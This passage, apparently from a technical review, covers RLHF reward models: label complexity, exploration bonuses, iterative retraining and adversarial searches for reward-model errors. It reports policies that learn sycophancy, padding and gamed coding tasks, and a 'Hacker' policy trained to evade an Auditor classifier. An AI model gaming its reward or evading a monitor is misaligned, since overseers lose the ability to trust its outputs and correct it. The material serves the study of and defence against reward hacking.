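The factor e^(2·R_max) is about 3,000 when rewards span 4 points and nearly 9 million when they span 8. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration*, trace it to uninformative comparisons. Suppose a weak answer has a reward of 0, a good one 6 and the best one 8. The good and best answers beat the weak one 99.75% and 99.97% of the time, and telling those rates apart takes thousands of labels. Comparing the two directly takes far fewer, because the best answer beats the good one 88% of the time. Chen and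 colleagues therefore periodically replace the opponent with the latest policy, and report the first guarantee in which the number of labels needed grows only polynomially with the range of rewards.

All these results assume realisability, which means that the learner can represent the true reward function or the policy that is best under it. If raters care whether a claim is true but no setting of the reward model's parameters tracks truth, the assumption fails, and more labels may never remove the error. Realisability is the formal version of the premise that the reward model can generalise from its corrections.

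| | Ross and colleagues | Xie and colleagues | Wu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels are correct | Assumed | Assumed, apart from random noise | Assumed, apart from random noise |
| One model can fit all the labels | Not assumed, but the bound is weak otherwise | Assumed | Assumed |
| Earlier labels are kept | Part of the method | Part of the method | Part of the method |
| Sampling without an exploration bonus is enough | Proved for imitation | Disproved for a weak KL penalty | Proved, at a cost that grows as e^(1/β) |
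| The policy stays within limits | Not needed | Assumed | Proved from the KL penalty |

None of them proves that the labels are correct. The preference theorems allow only the noise that the Bradley-Terry formula produces from the true reward. If raters share mistakes, their judgement J generates the labels instead. The proofs still hold with J in place of the true reward, but they then show that the loop approaches the policy raters would judge best. In the five-answer example, that policy gives the wrong answer that raters can't check.

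If raters never misjudge an answer by more than b in either direction, and they rate a policy within ε of the policy they rate highest, then that policy is at most ε + 2b worse than the truly best one. The 2b arises because raters may underrate the best policy's answers by b and overrate the chosen policy's by b. Further labels reduce ε but not the 2b that comes from rater error.

### Good answers the policy never tries

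Labelling the policy's favourite answers exposes overrated ones, but a good answer whose score starts too low can go unnoticed, as could happen in the five-answer example. *Data-dependent Exploration for Online Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Zhang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) describes how this happens in practice. A few unfavourable comparisons lead the policy to abandon a whole region of answers, and the misjudgement can then last for many rounds.

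Xie and colleagues prove that the problem can be severe even with only two possible answers. Ordinary online DPO compares pairs of the current policy's own answers, so it may never try the better answer if the starting policy rarely gives it. With constant probability, every policy it produces in the first ½ · e^(1/(8β)) rounds has a shortfall of at least 1/8. This period lasts about 134,000 comparisons when β = 0.01 and 36 billion when β = 0.005.

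The usual remedy is optimism, treating an uncertain answer as though it were as good as the data allow. The policy then either finds an improvement or gets a label that corrects the estimate. Xie and colleagues do this by adding one term to the training objective that moves probability away from the starting policy's typical answers. They also take the second answer in each pair from the starting policy, because drawing both from the current policy can stop exploration. This conflicts with Chen and colleagues' advice to avoid weak opponents. A possible compromise is to draw the second answer from a mixture of earlier policies, which Xie and colleagues' guarantee also covers. This resembles Bai and colleagues' practice of showing raters outputs from several versions of the policy.

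Zhang and colleagues calculate the bonus from the comparisons already collected. They represent each pair of answers as a vector ψ, the difference between the language model's internal representations of the two answers. A matrix V summarises the past pairs. The bonus is proportional to √(ψᵀV⁻¹ψ), which is large when the two answers differ in a way that few earlier pairs did. If many earlier pairs differed in length and few in tone, a new pair that differs in tone gets a larger bonus than one that differs in length. The guarantee behind the formula assumes that the true reward is linear in these representations.

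Wu and colleagues' result appears to contradict this. Their method has no bonus. It follows the current best estimate and takes the second answer from the starting policy, yet its regret grows only logarithmically. This is possible because the penalty keeps each answer's probability at or above e^(−1/β) times its starting value, so the policy never completely abandons an answer it began with. With β = 1, as in their simulations with six possible answers, every answer keeps being sampled. But their bound includes a factor of e^(1/β), which makes it too large to be useful at β = 0.01, and Xie and colleagues' example applies there.

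It isn't known whether a method that learns from comparisons can have both the fast rate and a modest constant. *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (2025) presents a method without the exponential factor, but the method's regret grows as T^((β+1)/(β+2)), or T^(2/3) when β is 1. The paper conjectures that some loss of speed is unavoidable.

The number of labels that exploration needs also depends on the starting policy. *Sharp Analysis for KL-Regularized Contextual Bandits and RLHF* (2024) analyses a simpler case in which raters give absolute scores. Up to a logarithmic factor, its method needs the larger of D²/β² and 1/(βε) labels, where ε is the target shortfall and D measures how poorly the starting policy covers the possible answers. Poor coverage therefore increases the number of labels needed only when the target is loose.

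A developer who only wanted to close exploits could skip exploration, since an answer the policy never gives can't be an exploit. But the policy would then keep giving mediocre answers that the reward model scores accurately. Answers that no rater has compared include both undiscovered improvements and undiscovered exploits, and a bonus for uncertainty makes the policy produce more of both. This is useful while raters are labelling its outputs but harmful if the same policy goes to users.

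## Experiments in which retraining made the reward model harder to exploit

In the earliest test of fresh labels, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, trained agents to play video games using comparisons between clips of play a second or two long. They collected the comparisons throughout training in some runs and all at the start in others. For this test, a program that knew the game's real score supplied the labels, about 5,500 for each Atari game.

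Agents did badly when their reward models were trained only on early labels. In Pong, some learned to avoid losing points but not to score, and they played extremely long volleys that repeated the same moves. Christiano and colleagues attributed this to the way an agent's play changes as it learns. A reward model fitted to early play had captured only part of the score, and the agent maximised that part.

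Bai and colleagues later ran a similar test on language models with human raters. Their weekly retraining kept producing better policies, but each new reward model was also trained on more data than the last, which alone might have explained the improvement. So they trained two reward models on about 44,000 comparisons each. The first was trained only on answers from the original models. The second was trained on comparisons drawn equally from those models, from answers that an earlier reward model had selected out of several samples, and from the weekly policies. They then trained a policy against each reward model, and crowdworkers clearly preferred the answers of the policy trained against the second.

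This shows that labels on a trained policy's outputs are more useful than the same number of labels on the starting policy's outputs. But the crowdworkers' preferences measure J, so they can't reveal errors that raters share. The test also compared only two finished policies, so it provides little evidence about how exploits change from one round to the next.

### Four rounds with a simulated rater

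Wolf and colleagues studied four rounds of retraining. Their policy had 410 million parameters, and their reward models had 70 million, or 160 million in some runs. A reward model with 7 billion parameters replaced the raters. In each round, the policy wrote two answers to each of 1,000 instructions, the large model picked the better answer, and a new reward model learned from those choices. The policy then trained for 6,000 steps. Every 300 steps, the researchers scored its answers to 2,000 unseen instructions with both the new reward model and the large one. They ran almost every configuration with eight random seeds. Because the large model also defines quality, the results cover only errors in learning its preferences.

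In the first round, the gold score collapsed once the policy had diverged more than about 200 nats from its starting point, and it eventually fell below zero. By the fourth round, the gold score stayed positive at high divergence however the developer reused old labels. Keeping all the labels and restarting the policy from the original model worked best. With this combination, the gap between the reward model's score and the gold score narrowed from round to round, and the policy reached a higher gold score at the same divergence.

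Most of the improvement came early, and gains flattened after about three rounds. Some overoptimisation remained after the fourth round in every configuration. Wolf and colleagues also compared the two models' full score distributions, which matched most closely once the policy's answers resembled those in the latest comparisons. As the policy moved further from those answers, the distributions diverged again in all four rounds, fastest in the first. Retraining had widened the range of answers that the reward model scored reliably, but enough policy training could still take the policy outside that range.

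The reward model's size affected which alternatives to keeping all the labels worked. With 70 million parameters, averaging either the scores or the parameters of all the reward models so far did about as well as using the latest model alone. With 160 million, averaging the scores or taking the lowest score came close to the results of keeping all the labels. Both methods require running every old reward model during policy training.

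A better reward model did not always correct a policy that had already learned an exploit. When Wolf and colleagues continued training from the previous round's policy, it overoptimised again in the second round, and its average gold score never rose above zero in the third or fourth. The continued policy's outputs had become too uniform. Runs that reused labels in the same way but restarted the policy improved in every round. Interpolating between the old starting point and the latest policy gave steadier progress, but it didn't fix the runs that had overoptimised most.

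The loop would stop changing if it reached what Wolf and colleagues, borrowing from work on predictions that alter what they predict, call a performatively stable reward model. Its parameters φ* satisfy

φ* = argmin over φ of the average loss of R_φ on D(φ*)

where D(φ*) is the distribution of prompts and answers that results from training a policy against the reward model with parameters φ*. Retraining such a model on its own policy's outputs would return the same model. Repeated retraining approaches a stable model quickly if the loss is smooth and strongly convex, and if a small change in the reward model causes only a small change in the policy's outputs. Policy training generally violates the last condition. If two answers score 6.0 and 5.9, adding 0.2 to the second is enough to switch a fully trained policy from one to the other. So nothing guarantees that the loop settles, and four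 rounds are too few to tell whether it would.

### Fresh labels or just more labels?

In the best configuration, the fourth reward model learned from four times as many comparisons as the first. Wolf and colleagues attribute the advantage of keeping all the earlier comparisons partly to the amount of data, since Gao and colleagues had found that more data reduces overoptimisation. The experiment would then be evidence for using more data, and only weak evidence about the effect of retraining.

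Two of the other configurations kept the training set at its original size. One used only the newest comparisons, so its fourth reward model learned from 1,000 pairs of answers by the third round's policy. The other drew equally from all the rounds, so only about a quarter of its pairs came from the starting policy. Both did much better than the first round, particularly at high divergence. Since the number of labels hadn't changed, their origin must matter. This evidence is weaker than for the other results, though, because the configuration with only the newest labels, which gives the cleanest comparison, ran with four seeds instead of eight.

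The experiment did not include a reward model trained on 4,000 comparisons of the starting policy's answers, so we can't tell how much of the extra benefit of keeping all the labels comes from their number and how much from their variety. Under the logarithmic rule that Aouad and colleagues derived for labels collected in advance, four times as many labels would add only about 1.4 nats, which suggests that number alone contributes little. But their theory describes a different setting. A direct test would take little compute, since one configuration took about 35 hours per seed on a single GPU, plus 18 hours for the large model to score the results.

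Bai and colleagues partly fill this gap with a comparison of equal-sized datasets, at a much larger scale and with human raters. Together, the two studies make it unlikely that retraining helps only by adding data.

The models in the simulation are tiny by current standards, and in most runs the policy was several times larger than the reward model it trained against. A larger reward model might generalise better from its corrections, but a more capable policy might find errors that a model with 410 million parameters never would.

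### Searching for errors before the policy finds them

Ordinary retraining waits for the policy to stumble on an exploit. *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* describes a method called Adv-RM, which trains a second policy to look for overrated outputs on purpose. It needs two reward models, R₁, the one under test, and R₂, trained separately. The searching policy earns

R₁(x, y) − λ·R₂(x, y), provided that R₁(x, y) > T(x)

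where T(x) is the average score that R₁ gives to ordinary answers to the prompt, and λ is usually around 10. An output that R₁ scores at 1 and R₂ at −2 therefore earns 21. The policy has a strong incentive to find answers that the first model likes and the second one hates.

The method keeps outputs on which the two models disagree far more than on ordinary answers. It pairs each output with an ordinary answer that R₁ rated above average, and labels the ordinary answer as better. It then adds about 1,000 of these pairs to the original comparisons, trains a new reward model from scratch on the combined data, and starts the search again.

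Disagreement between reward models is generally a poor guide to quality. In a simulation with a gold model, its correlation with the gold score was only −0.05 for ordinary answers, but −0.70 for the searching policy's outputs, where disagreement was much larger. The method can therefore use strong disagreement to find bad answers, but penalising every small disagreement during policy training would help little.

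The search found serious errors in three leading reward models. One gave high scores to answers that only repeated the prompt, another to long answers with gibberish in the middle, and a third to answers without punctuation. Human judges confirmed that the higher-scoring answer was worse in 100%, 83% and 79% of the test pairs, respectively. Ordinary policy training produced such failures in only 18% to 24% of pairs when it ran for three times as long as it took to reach its best result. Its outputs were often decent answers with too much formatting.

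The repaired reward models were smaller, with 8 billion parameters. After two rounds of repair, the search no longer succeeded against them. New policies trained against them also stayed better than the initial model for two to three times as many steps as policies trained against ordinary reward models. This second result matters more, because ordinary training reinforces any output that scores highly, whether or not the two models disagree. However, the new policies' peak quality was only slightly higher. Most of the benefit was that quality declined later, which can mean that an exploit takes longer to find.

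The search's failure after two rounds doesn't establish that few errors remained, because each round used the same search method, which may have run out of errors it could find. Errors that the two models share are especially likely to survive. If both models give a padded answer a score of 3, the searching policy receives a reward of 3 − 30 = −27 and learns to avoid such answers. Two reward models trained on the same comparisons would probably share most of the biases in those comparisons.

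Adding more than about 1,000 pairs made later policies worse, which is another sign that the search was narrow. *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* suggests that the outputs the search found were too similar and that the reward model overfitted to them. Two rounds of the search also triple the total computation, from 224 to 672 processor-hours.

*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (Juneja, Nathani and Wang, 2025) applies a related idea to mathematics. One model, the generator, rewrites correct solution steps to contain errors, and a reward model learns to spot them. An automatic comparison with the reference solution checks whether each rewritten step is really wrong. The training data also includes errors from earlier versions of the generator, so that the reward model can still detect them. Solvers that used the resulting reward model to choose their steps were on average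 3.4 percentage points more accurate than solvers that used the best alternative. But they chose from at most five samples per step, which puts far less pressure on a reward model than thousands of steps of policy training.

### Searching a repaired system again

In *ARES*, Liang, Ma and colleagues (2026) searched for harmful behaviour in a policy and its reward model together. A third model wrote harmful requests, along with a harmful and a safe response to each. A request exposed a failure if the policy gave a harmful answer, the reward model scored the harmful response too highly, or both. The researchers first retrained the reward model on its failures, then trained the policy against the repaired version. They added general examples to both stages to keep the models useful.

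They then ran the search again on the repaired system, and the share of requests that exposed a failure fell from 63.5% to 4.3%. The remaining failures were also different, involving more complicated reasoning or requests on which people could reasonably disagree. If the repair had only moved the exploits, the search would have found different failures at a similar rate, so a drop this large is much closer to removing exploits than to moving them.

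The reward model's contribution to the drop is less clear. The 4.3% also includes failures of the policy, so a policy that refused more requests would lower it even if the reward model hadn't improved. The share of harmless requests that the policy wrongly refused did rise, from 7% to 10%. The second search also used the same categories of request as the first, so it couldn't find errors outside them. The harmful responses used to test the reward model came from a model told to write them, and a policy trained for thousands of steps to raise its score might find quite different ones.

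The study adds to the evidence that choosing the right examples to label helps more than labelling more of them. Liang and colleagues used a standard set of 10,800 safety comparisons in the same two-stage repair, and the resulting policy gave safe answers to 88% of the harmful requests in HarmBench. With only 2,000 examples from their own search, the policy gave safe answers to 91%. The two sets differ in style as well as origin, but the difference in size would have favoured the standard set.

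Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, compare retraining with a different remedy. A policy called the Hacker learns to score highly on a fixed reward model. A classifier called the Auditor learns to recognise the Hacker's exploits from the reward model's internal activations, while the Hacker learns to evade it. Ordinary policy training then uses the reward

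R(x, y) · A(x, y)^γ

where A is the Auditor's estimate of the probability that an answer is genuine. With γ = 2, an answer that the Auditor rates at 0.89 keeps about 79% of its reward, and one rated at 0.21 keeps about 4%. The reward model itself never changes, so this remedy says nothing about retraining.

The comparison that bears on retraining is one of the baselines. Beigi and colleagues trained a new reward model on the Hacker's outputs and ran ordinary policy training against it, without the Auditor. These are the results for a policy with 8 billion parameters:

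| | Before policy training | Original reward model | Retrained reward model | Original with Auditor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophantic answers | 34.1% | 67.6% | 43.1% | 36.4% |
| Average length in tokens | 142 | 341 | 184 | 157 |
| Coding tasks gamed | 3.8% | 56.9% | 32.3% | 18.4% |

Retraining removed 73% of the increase in sycophancy (agreeing with users at the expense of accuracy), 79% of the increase in length and 46% of the increase in gamed coding tasks. Retraining on Adv-RM's examples removed less of each (60%, 72% and 39%). That would make sense if sycophancy and length are biases that separately trained reward models share, because Adv-RM can't detect shared biases.

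An ordinary new policy, not the Hacker that had found the exploits, searched the repaired reward model. Beigi and colleagues interpret the remaining problem as evidence that a policy can eventually get around a one-time repair. But their final figures don't show whether a third of coding tasks were still gamed because the policy found a new trick or because the repair never fully removed the old one. Measuring the rate throughout training and describing the tricks in use would distinguish these explanations.

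The three measures also track only exploits the researchers already knew about. If the policy had replaced flattery with some new habit, as the counselling model of Baldo and colleagues might have done, the sycophancy figure would still have fallen. As some evidence of overall quality, a language model acting as judge preferred the trained policy's answers to the starting policy's slightly more often after retraining, for instance 64.8% of the time against 62.3% in the sycophancy test. However, the helpfulness score in that test fell from 79.2 to 70.4.

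One result suggests that a repair can also reduce exploits it did not target. An Auditor trained only on length exploits cut sycophancy from 72.4% to 42.1%, and one trained only on sycophancy cut average length from 347 to 178 tokens. The two exploits apparently leave similar traces inside the reward model. The Auditor trained on sycophancy had less effect on gamed code, which fell only from 61.3% to 48.2%. Nobody has shown here that retraining generalises in the same way. If it does, retraining on comparisons that penalise flattery would also reduce padding but would do much less against gamed code.

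### Refitting the reward model at every step

If exploits arise because the policy starts producing outputs unlike those that were labelled, a developer could update the reward model continually. *CORE* (Su, Han and colleagues, 2026) tested this with a model that generates short videos. The reward model scores the generator's compressed representation before it is turned into a visible video. Exploits appear very quickly in this setting. Against a fixed reward model, the average reward rose from 0.64 to 0.74 over 1,000 steps, while the share of test videos with noticeable motion fell from 68% to 28%. Without a term that kept the generator close to real videos, the output blurred within about 15 steps and had collapsed by step 100.

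Su and colleagues updated the scoring part of the reward model ten times for every update to the generator, using newly generated samples that no rater had looked at. The training data consisted of pairs of real videos for the same prompt, with the preferred one labeled. The reward model learned to score each new sample below the preferred video. It also learned to score the other real video below the preferred one, so that it couldn't succeed just by telling real videos from generated ones.

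Continual refitting failed when the generator was trained only to get a high score. The share of moving videos first rose to 84–90%, depending on the learning rate, then fell to 17–19%. Nearly motionless videos score well on consistency between frames, and those scores rose as the motion disappeared. Labels that were never more than one update old did not prevent this exploit. However, the labels were automatic, and a human rater might have objected to a still picture.

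The version that worked also changed the generator's objective. The generator got no further reward once its sample scored as high as the matching real video, and another term moved the reward model's internal representation of the sample closer to its representation of the real video. With these changes, 82% to 85% of the videos had noticeable motion in the detailed results, though the main table gives 87%.

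This is weak evidence that the reward model itself became harder to exploit. Su and colleagues report that it barely distinguished real from generated samples, giving both a score near 0.55. On 44% of its updates, the generator had already matched the real video's score and received no training signal from the reward. The improvement may therefore come from training the generator less hard against the reward model and from having it copy the motion of real videos. The generator searched for errors throughout training, but settling the question would require freezing the final reward model and training a new generator to score highly on it.

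The run was also short. Su and colleagues measured the successful generator after between 200 and 300 updates, judging by the training schedule. At the same learning rate, the version that later failed still produced moving videos 78% of the time after 200 updates, and its collapse appeared only in the next measurement, after 550.

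## Why a policy might find a new exploit after each repair

Retraining the reward model changes which outputs score highly, but policy training still searches for the highest score. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI alignment, expected that when programmers penalise a system's top-ranked option, the next would often be a close variant that the penalty doesn't cover. He called this problem "nearest unblocked strategy".

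### From one blocked option to the next

*Nearest unblocked strategy*, an article on Arbital, a website about mathematics and AI alignment, illustrates the problem by imagining an AI that aims to make people happy. The AI plans to give people heroin, so its programmers add a penalty for that, and it turns to cocaine. Once they have penalised every listed drug, it starts looking for a new one. When they penalise administering drugs in general, it plans to pay others to administer them, and later to run an advertising campaign that persuades people to take heroin voluntarily.

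The argument behind the story runs as follows:

1. The optimiser's aim is unchanged, so whatever made the blocked option attractive still counts in favour of its neighbours.
2. The space of options is rich, with more neighbours than anyone can list.
3. The repair is narrow. It covers the option that people saw and misses others that share its fault.
4. The next-best option therefore tends to resemble the blocked one.

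A policy might find a new exploit after each repair because nobody can check every possible answer to a prompt, and a reward model has no exact definition of a good answer. In noughts and crosses, a programmer who wants to keep a program out of the centre can check every other square and confirm that none works like the centre. Complexity alone doesn't cause the problem. Chess is also too complicated for people to identify every winning move, but a chess program doesn't need an endless series of patches because it has an exact definition of winning.

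Arbital predicts that repairs will be narrow because a simple word can stand for a complicated concept. "Poisonous" is one word, but the set of molecules it describes has a very complicated boundary, and a few labelled molecules would leave most of that boundary undetermined. If "low quality" is similar, labels on padded answers will not correct the reward model's scores for many other kinds of empty answer.

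The unchanged aim in the story matches retraining less closely. The programmers keep the original aim and add penalties to it, so cocaine has all the value that heroin had. Retraining fits a new reward model to the labels. This can remove the reason padding scored well, for instance by giving length less weight, instead of adding an exception for padding.

In a related objection, a commenter on the article agreed that maximising an explicit aim minus a list of penalties looked doomed, and so doubted that sensible researchers would build such a system. The response was that other advanced designs would probably also end up maximising something over a rich space. Policy training does this by design, although a KL penalty limits how far it goes.

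In the story, penalties often work until the AI becomes more capable and can think of new options. A developer who restarts the same policy and trains it equally hard in every round doesn't add options in this way, so the policy would move to another exploit only if it could already find one. Training for longer or switching to a larger policy may add new options.

### Banning an output or learning from the ban

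Suppose raters dislike replies that open with "Okay", so a programmer subtracts a point from every such reply. The policy might then switch to "Sure" and, once a second rule penalizes that, to "Great question". Each new opening would need its own rule. A system that generalized from the rules instead of only following them might infer after two or three that raters dislike stock openings in general.

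A retrained reward model is a learner of this kind, since it has to infer what the comparisons it receives have in common. The comparisons don't determine how far it should generalise. "Okay is bad" and "stock openings are bad" fit the same labels equally well, and if the network learns the narrower rule, retraining works much like a hand-written patch. This argument therefore challenges the premise about generalising from corrections more than the other four premises for closing.

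*How to post-train on a surrogate* (Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues, 2026) analyses the extreme case, in which a label corrects only the exact output it describes. A model can produce one good answer or any of many bad ones. An automatic judge overrates all the bad answers equally, but it looks accurate on typical outputs because the model rarely gives a bad answer at the start.

Suppose there are 1,000 bad answers, which together make up 1% of the starting policy's output. Dandapanthula and colleagues prove that labelling even 186,000 of that policy's answers is not enough. With at least 95% probability, the corrected reward model still overrates enough bad answers that strong optimisation makes nearly every output bad. About 20,000 labels are enough if the developer draws the answers from what they call the envelope, a distribution that gives extra weight to rare answers that optimisation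 might make common. In their experiments on clinical notes and sycophancy, labelling answers from the envelope reduced reward hacking, but labelling the starting model's outputs did not.

The theorem covers a single batch of labels, but a developer could label 1,000 outputs of each newly trained policy. Suppose almost all of the first policy's outputs are drawn equally from 1,000 different bad answers. The first batch repairs only about 632 of them, because many of the samples are repeats. The next policy moves to the other 368. A second batch leaves about 24 unrepaired, and a third repairs those. M, the largest learning error within the policy's reach, stays the same until the last repair and then drops to zero.

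Repairing a million bad answers with the same number of labels per round would take at least 1,000 rounds, and a developer who ran only ten would conclude that retraining only moves exploits. The number of rounds depends on how many exploits need separate repairs. If each label also corrected 999 similar answers, repairing a million bad answers would take no more labels than repairing a thousand that each needed their own.

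### Average accuracy and the worst error

Errors like these barely affect the reward model's average accuracy. Suppose the reward model overrates one output in 10,000 by 10 points and scores every other output correctly. Its average error is 0.001 points and its average squared error is 0.01. A test set of 10,000 comparisons would contain only about two pairs with an overrated output. But if a policy learned to produce only overrated outputs, the reward model would be wrong by 10 points every time.

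The gap between the two figures depends on how far the policy has moved. Let ε² be the average squared error on the starting policy's outputs, and let C be the average, over the trained policy's outputs, of how many times more probable each has become. Then

average error on the trained policy's outputs ≤ √(C · ε²)

In the example, C is 10,000 and the bound is √(10,000 × 0.01) = 10, which the policy reaches. A small average error therefore gives much weaker protection when a policy makes rare outputs common than when it stays close to its starting point.

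A cleverer way of using the reward model can't remove the problem entirely. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, prove that for any method of choosing answers with an imperfect reward model, there is a case in which the method falls short of some better policy by at least

¼ · √(C · ε²)

where C now describes the better policy. With the same numbers, the shortfall is 2.5 points. Roughly, the method can't tell a rare answer that deserves its high score from one that doesn't. If it trusts high scores, it may choose the overrated answer, and if it distrusts them, it may miss the excellent one.

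The result concerns a worst case, and real reward models may do better. But Huang and colleagues also found the familiar pattern on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. As they chose the highest-scoring answer from more samples, accuracy rose and then fell, while the reward model's score stayed high.

The same formula applies after retraining, with the latest policy as the starting point, so the argument that retraining removes exploits depends on the policy changing little between rounds.

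### The cost of searching past a repair

Choosing the best of n samples is the simplest kind of optimisation against a reward model, and the effect of a repair on it is easy to calculate. Suppose that a share p of outputs is so badly overrated that any one of them outscores every ordinary output. The probability that n independent samples include at least one is

1 − (1 − p)^n

If each sample has a one in 10,000 chance of containing an exploit, the probability of finding at least one in 10,000 independent samples is 63%. If retraining halves the chance per sample, that probability falls to 39%, but drawing 20,000 samples brings it back to 63%.

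In terms of divergence, the larger search costs very little. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) gives an upper bound on the KL divergence between the best-of-n policy and the starting policy:

ln n − (n − 1)/n

This comes to 8.21 nats for 10,000 samples and 8.90 nats for 20,000, so undoing the repair adds about 0.69 nats. The bound is close to the true value when each answer is very rare. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) reaches a similar figure by starting with a cruder bound, roughly ln n for rare answers, and finding that it is too high by (n − 1)/n.

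More generally, a repair that makes overrated outputs k times rarer takes about ln k extra nats to undo, which is 2.3 nats for a tenfold repair and 6.9 for a thousandfold one. The number of samples needed grows much faster, reaching 10 million for the thousandfold repair. Reinforcement learning can use fewer samples because each time the policy produces an overrated output, training makes that output and similar ones more likely.

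The calculation assumes that retraining removes some overrated outputs, leaves the others as overrated as before, and creates no new ones. Under these assumptions M stays the same, so the repair fits the definition of relocation no matter how rare the remaining exploits become.

If a repair generalises to all the overrated outputs, drawing more samples does not restore the exploit. Suppose ordinary scores follow a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and overrated outputs score 10. The best of 10,000 ordinary outputs scores about 3.9, so a single overrated output wins easily. If retraining on labels for a few overrated outputs lowers the scores of all of them to 2, they almost never win. Doubling the number of samples makes them even less likely to win, because the best ordinary output then scores about 4.0.

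### Retraining as a game

The loop resembles a two-player game in which each move responds to the other player's last one. The policy chooses outputs to maximise its score, and the reward model changes the scores to match the raters' judgements.

In the five-answer example, a loop that kept only the newest label went back and forth between padding and flattery. If the policy has just those two and the honest answer to choose from, keeping both labels ends the cycle:

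| Labels in the training set | Honest | Padded | Flattering | Policy's next choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Padding only | 6 | 4 | 8 | Flattering |
| Flattery only | 6 | 9 | 4.5 | Padded |
| Both | 6 | 4 | 4.5 | Honest |

If a developer retrains the reward model on only the latest labels, this can correct the latest exploit but leave the policy able to use others, including ones that earlier labels had corrected. Wolf and colleagues got their best results by keeping all the labels.

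A reward model can also cycle without forgetting anything about particular outputs, if correcting one fault produces the opposite one. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) gives a small mathematical example that can be adapted to answer length. Let θ be the length that the reward model scores highest, from 0 for a single line to 1 for an answer padded to the limit, and suppose the policy writes answers of that length. If θ is at least ½, raters always ask for something shorter, and retraining on their labels alone sets θ to 0. If θ is below ½, they always ask for something longer, and retraining sets it to 1. θ therefore alternates between 0 and 1, and no value of θ stays the same after retraining.

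If the developer instead keeps every label and sets θ to their average, the lengths starting from 1 are 0, ½, ⅓, ½, ⅖, ½, and they approach ½. In Perdomo and colleagues' example, ½ is also the value with the smallest loss. Keeping old labels ends the large swings here even though no stable value exists.

Some methods explicitly set up training as a game between the language model and the reward model. Wang and colleagues describe one called APO, which alternates between training the language model to score highly and training the reward model against the language model's outputs. APO doesn't need new human labels at every step, which saves money but means that at some steps no rater checks whether the reward model has changed in the right direction.

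### When repeated retraining settles down

Perdomo and colleagues call a prediction performative when acting on it changes the outcome it was meant to predict. A bank that expects a borrower to default may charge a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. A reward model is performative because training a policy on its scores changes the outputs it scores next.

Their theorem gives a condition under which repeated retraining converges to a single stable model:

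ε < γ / β

The three constants have the following meanings:

- ε is the sensitivity of the data to the model. If the model's parameters change by a distance d, the distribution of data changes by at most εd. Perdomo and colleagues measure that change by the earth mover's distance, the smallest average distance by which one would have to shift the examples to turn one distribution into the other.
- β is the smoothness of the loss, and has nothing to do with the weight of the KL penalty. It limits how quickly the slope of the loss can change when the data or the parameters change.
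- γ is the strength of the loss's curvature. A large γ means that the loss rises steeply on both sides of its minimum, so a moderate change in the data doesn't move the minimum far.

Each round multiplies the distance to the stable model by at most εβ/γ. After ten rounds, a ratio of 0.5 leaves at most about 0.1% of the starting distance, while a ratio of 0.95 may leave about 60%. *Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction* (Khorsandi, Gupta and colleagues, 2024) proves that for some problems convergence is no faster than this bound guarantees.

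Khorsandi and colleagues also study the effect of including old data. In a framework with somewhat different constants, retraining on only the latest data converges if a similar ratio is below 1. Training on an equal mixture of the last two rounds raises that limit to about 1.155, which they describe as a modest improvement. In this theory, old data makes it easier for retraining to converge, but the stable models are the same as before.

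The KL penalty has a larger effect, because it controls how sharply the policy responds to score changes. In the earlier example, two answers score 6.0 and 5.9. If the starting policy gives them equally often and retraining adds 0.2 to the second, then with a penalty weight of 1 the second answer's probability rises only from 47.5% to 52.5%. With a weight of 0.1 it rises from 27% to 73%, and with a weight of 0.01 it rises from nearly zero to nearly one. A weak penalty therefore makes ε very large and the condition hard to meet.

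Deep networks don't meet the curvature requirement. Perdomo and colleagues show that retraining can fail to converge if any one of the assumptions doesn't hold, and *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey, repeats that convergence isn't guaranteed in such cases. A particular retraining loop might still converge.

Retraining can converge and still produce a bad model. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic, 2021) constructs a problem in which it converges to the worst possible one. In a version with β = γ = 1 and ε = 0.75, a model with parameter θ produces data at 0.75θ, and its loss on that data is −0.25θ², where lower is better. Retraining on the data gives a new parameter of 0.75θ. Starting from 1, the parameter falls to 0.75, then 0.56, and approaches 0. The loss rises from −0.25 to −0.14 to −0.08 and approaches 0, its highest possible value.

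Each round in this example finds the best model for the data that the previous model produced, even though the new model will produce different data. Perdomo and colleagues do prove that a stable model is close to the best one when ε is small enough relative to γ and the loss doesn't depend too steeply on the data. Miller and colleagues reply that this guarantee is often too loose to be useful.

The five-answer example also reached a bad stable point when the honest answer's starting score was too low. Raters' labels kept matching the flattering answer's score, so each retraining produced the same reward model.

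Wang and colleagues argue in their survey that as a policy and its evaluator adapt to each other, they often converge on common blind spots instead of removing them. The risk is greatest when no outside judgement corrects the process, for example when a model grades its own answers. In one such system covered by the survey, URPO, the model's self-generated rewards often failed to produce a reliable judge without human preference data.

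Fresh human labels supply an outside judgement, so a shared error can persist only if nobody labels the outputs that would expose it or if the raters make the same mistake as the reward model. The survey has little evidence on how often either happens. It cites two works for the general claim. In one, by Wolf and colleagues, the reward models came closer to the simulated rater over the rounds. The other is about a monitor that reads a model's reasoning.

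### Why the exploits might run out

Exploits can't keep moving forever if there are only so many to find. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) analyses a loop that corrects the current reward using comparisons between a reference policy and the policy trained on that reward. It proves a limit on the total regret over all rounds that matches earlier results up to a constant factor. If such a total grows more slowly than the number of rounds, exploits of a fixed size can't appear in every round. But the proof assumes that the true reward is a weighted sum of given features, which limits the number of independent errors. For a large language model scoring free text, that number is unknown.

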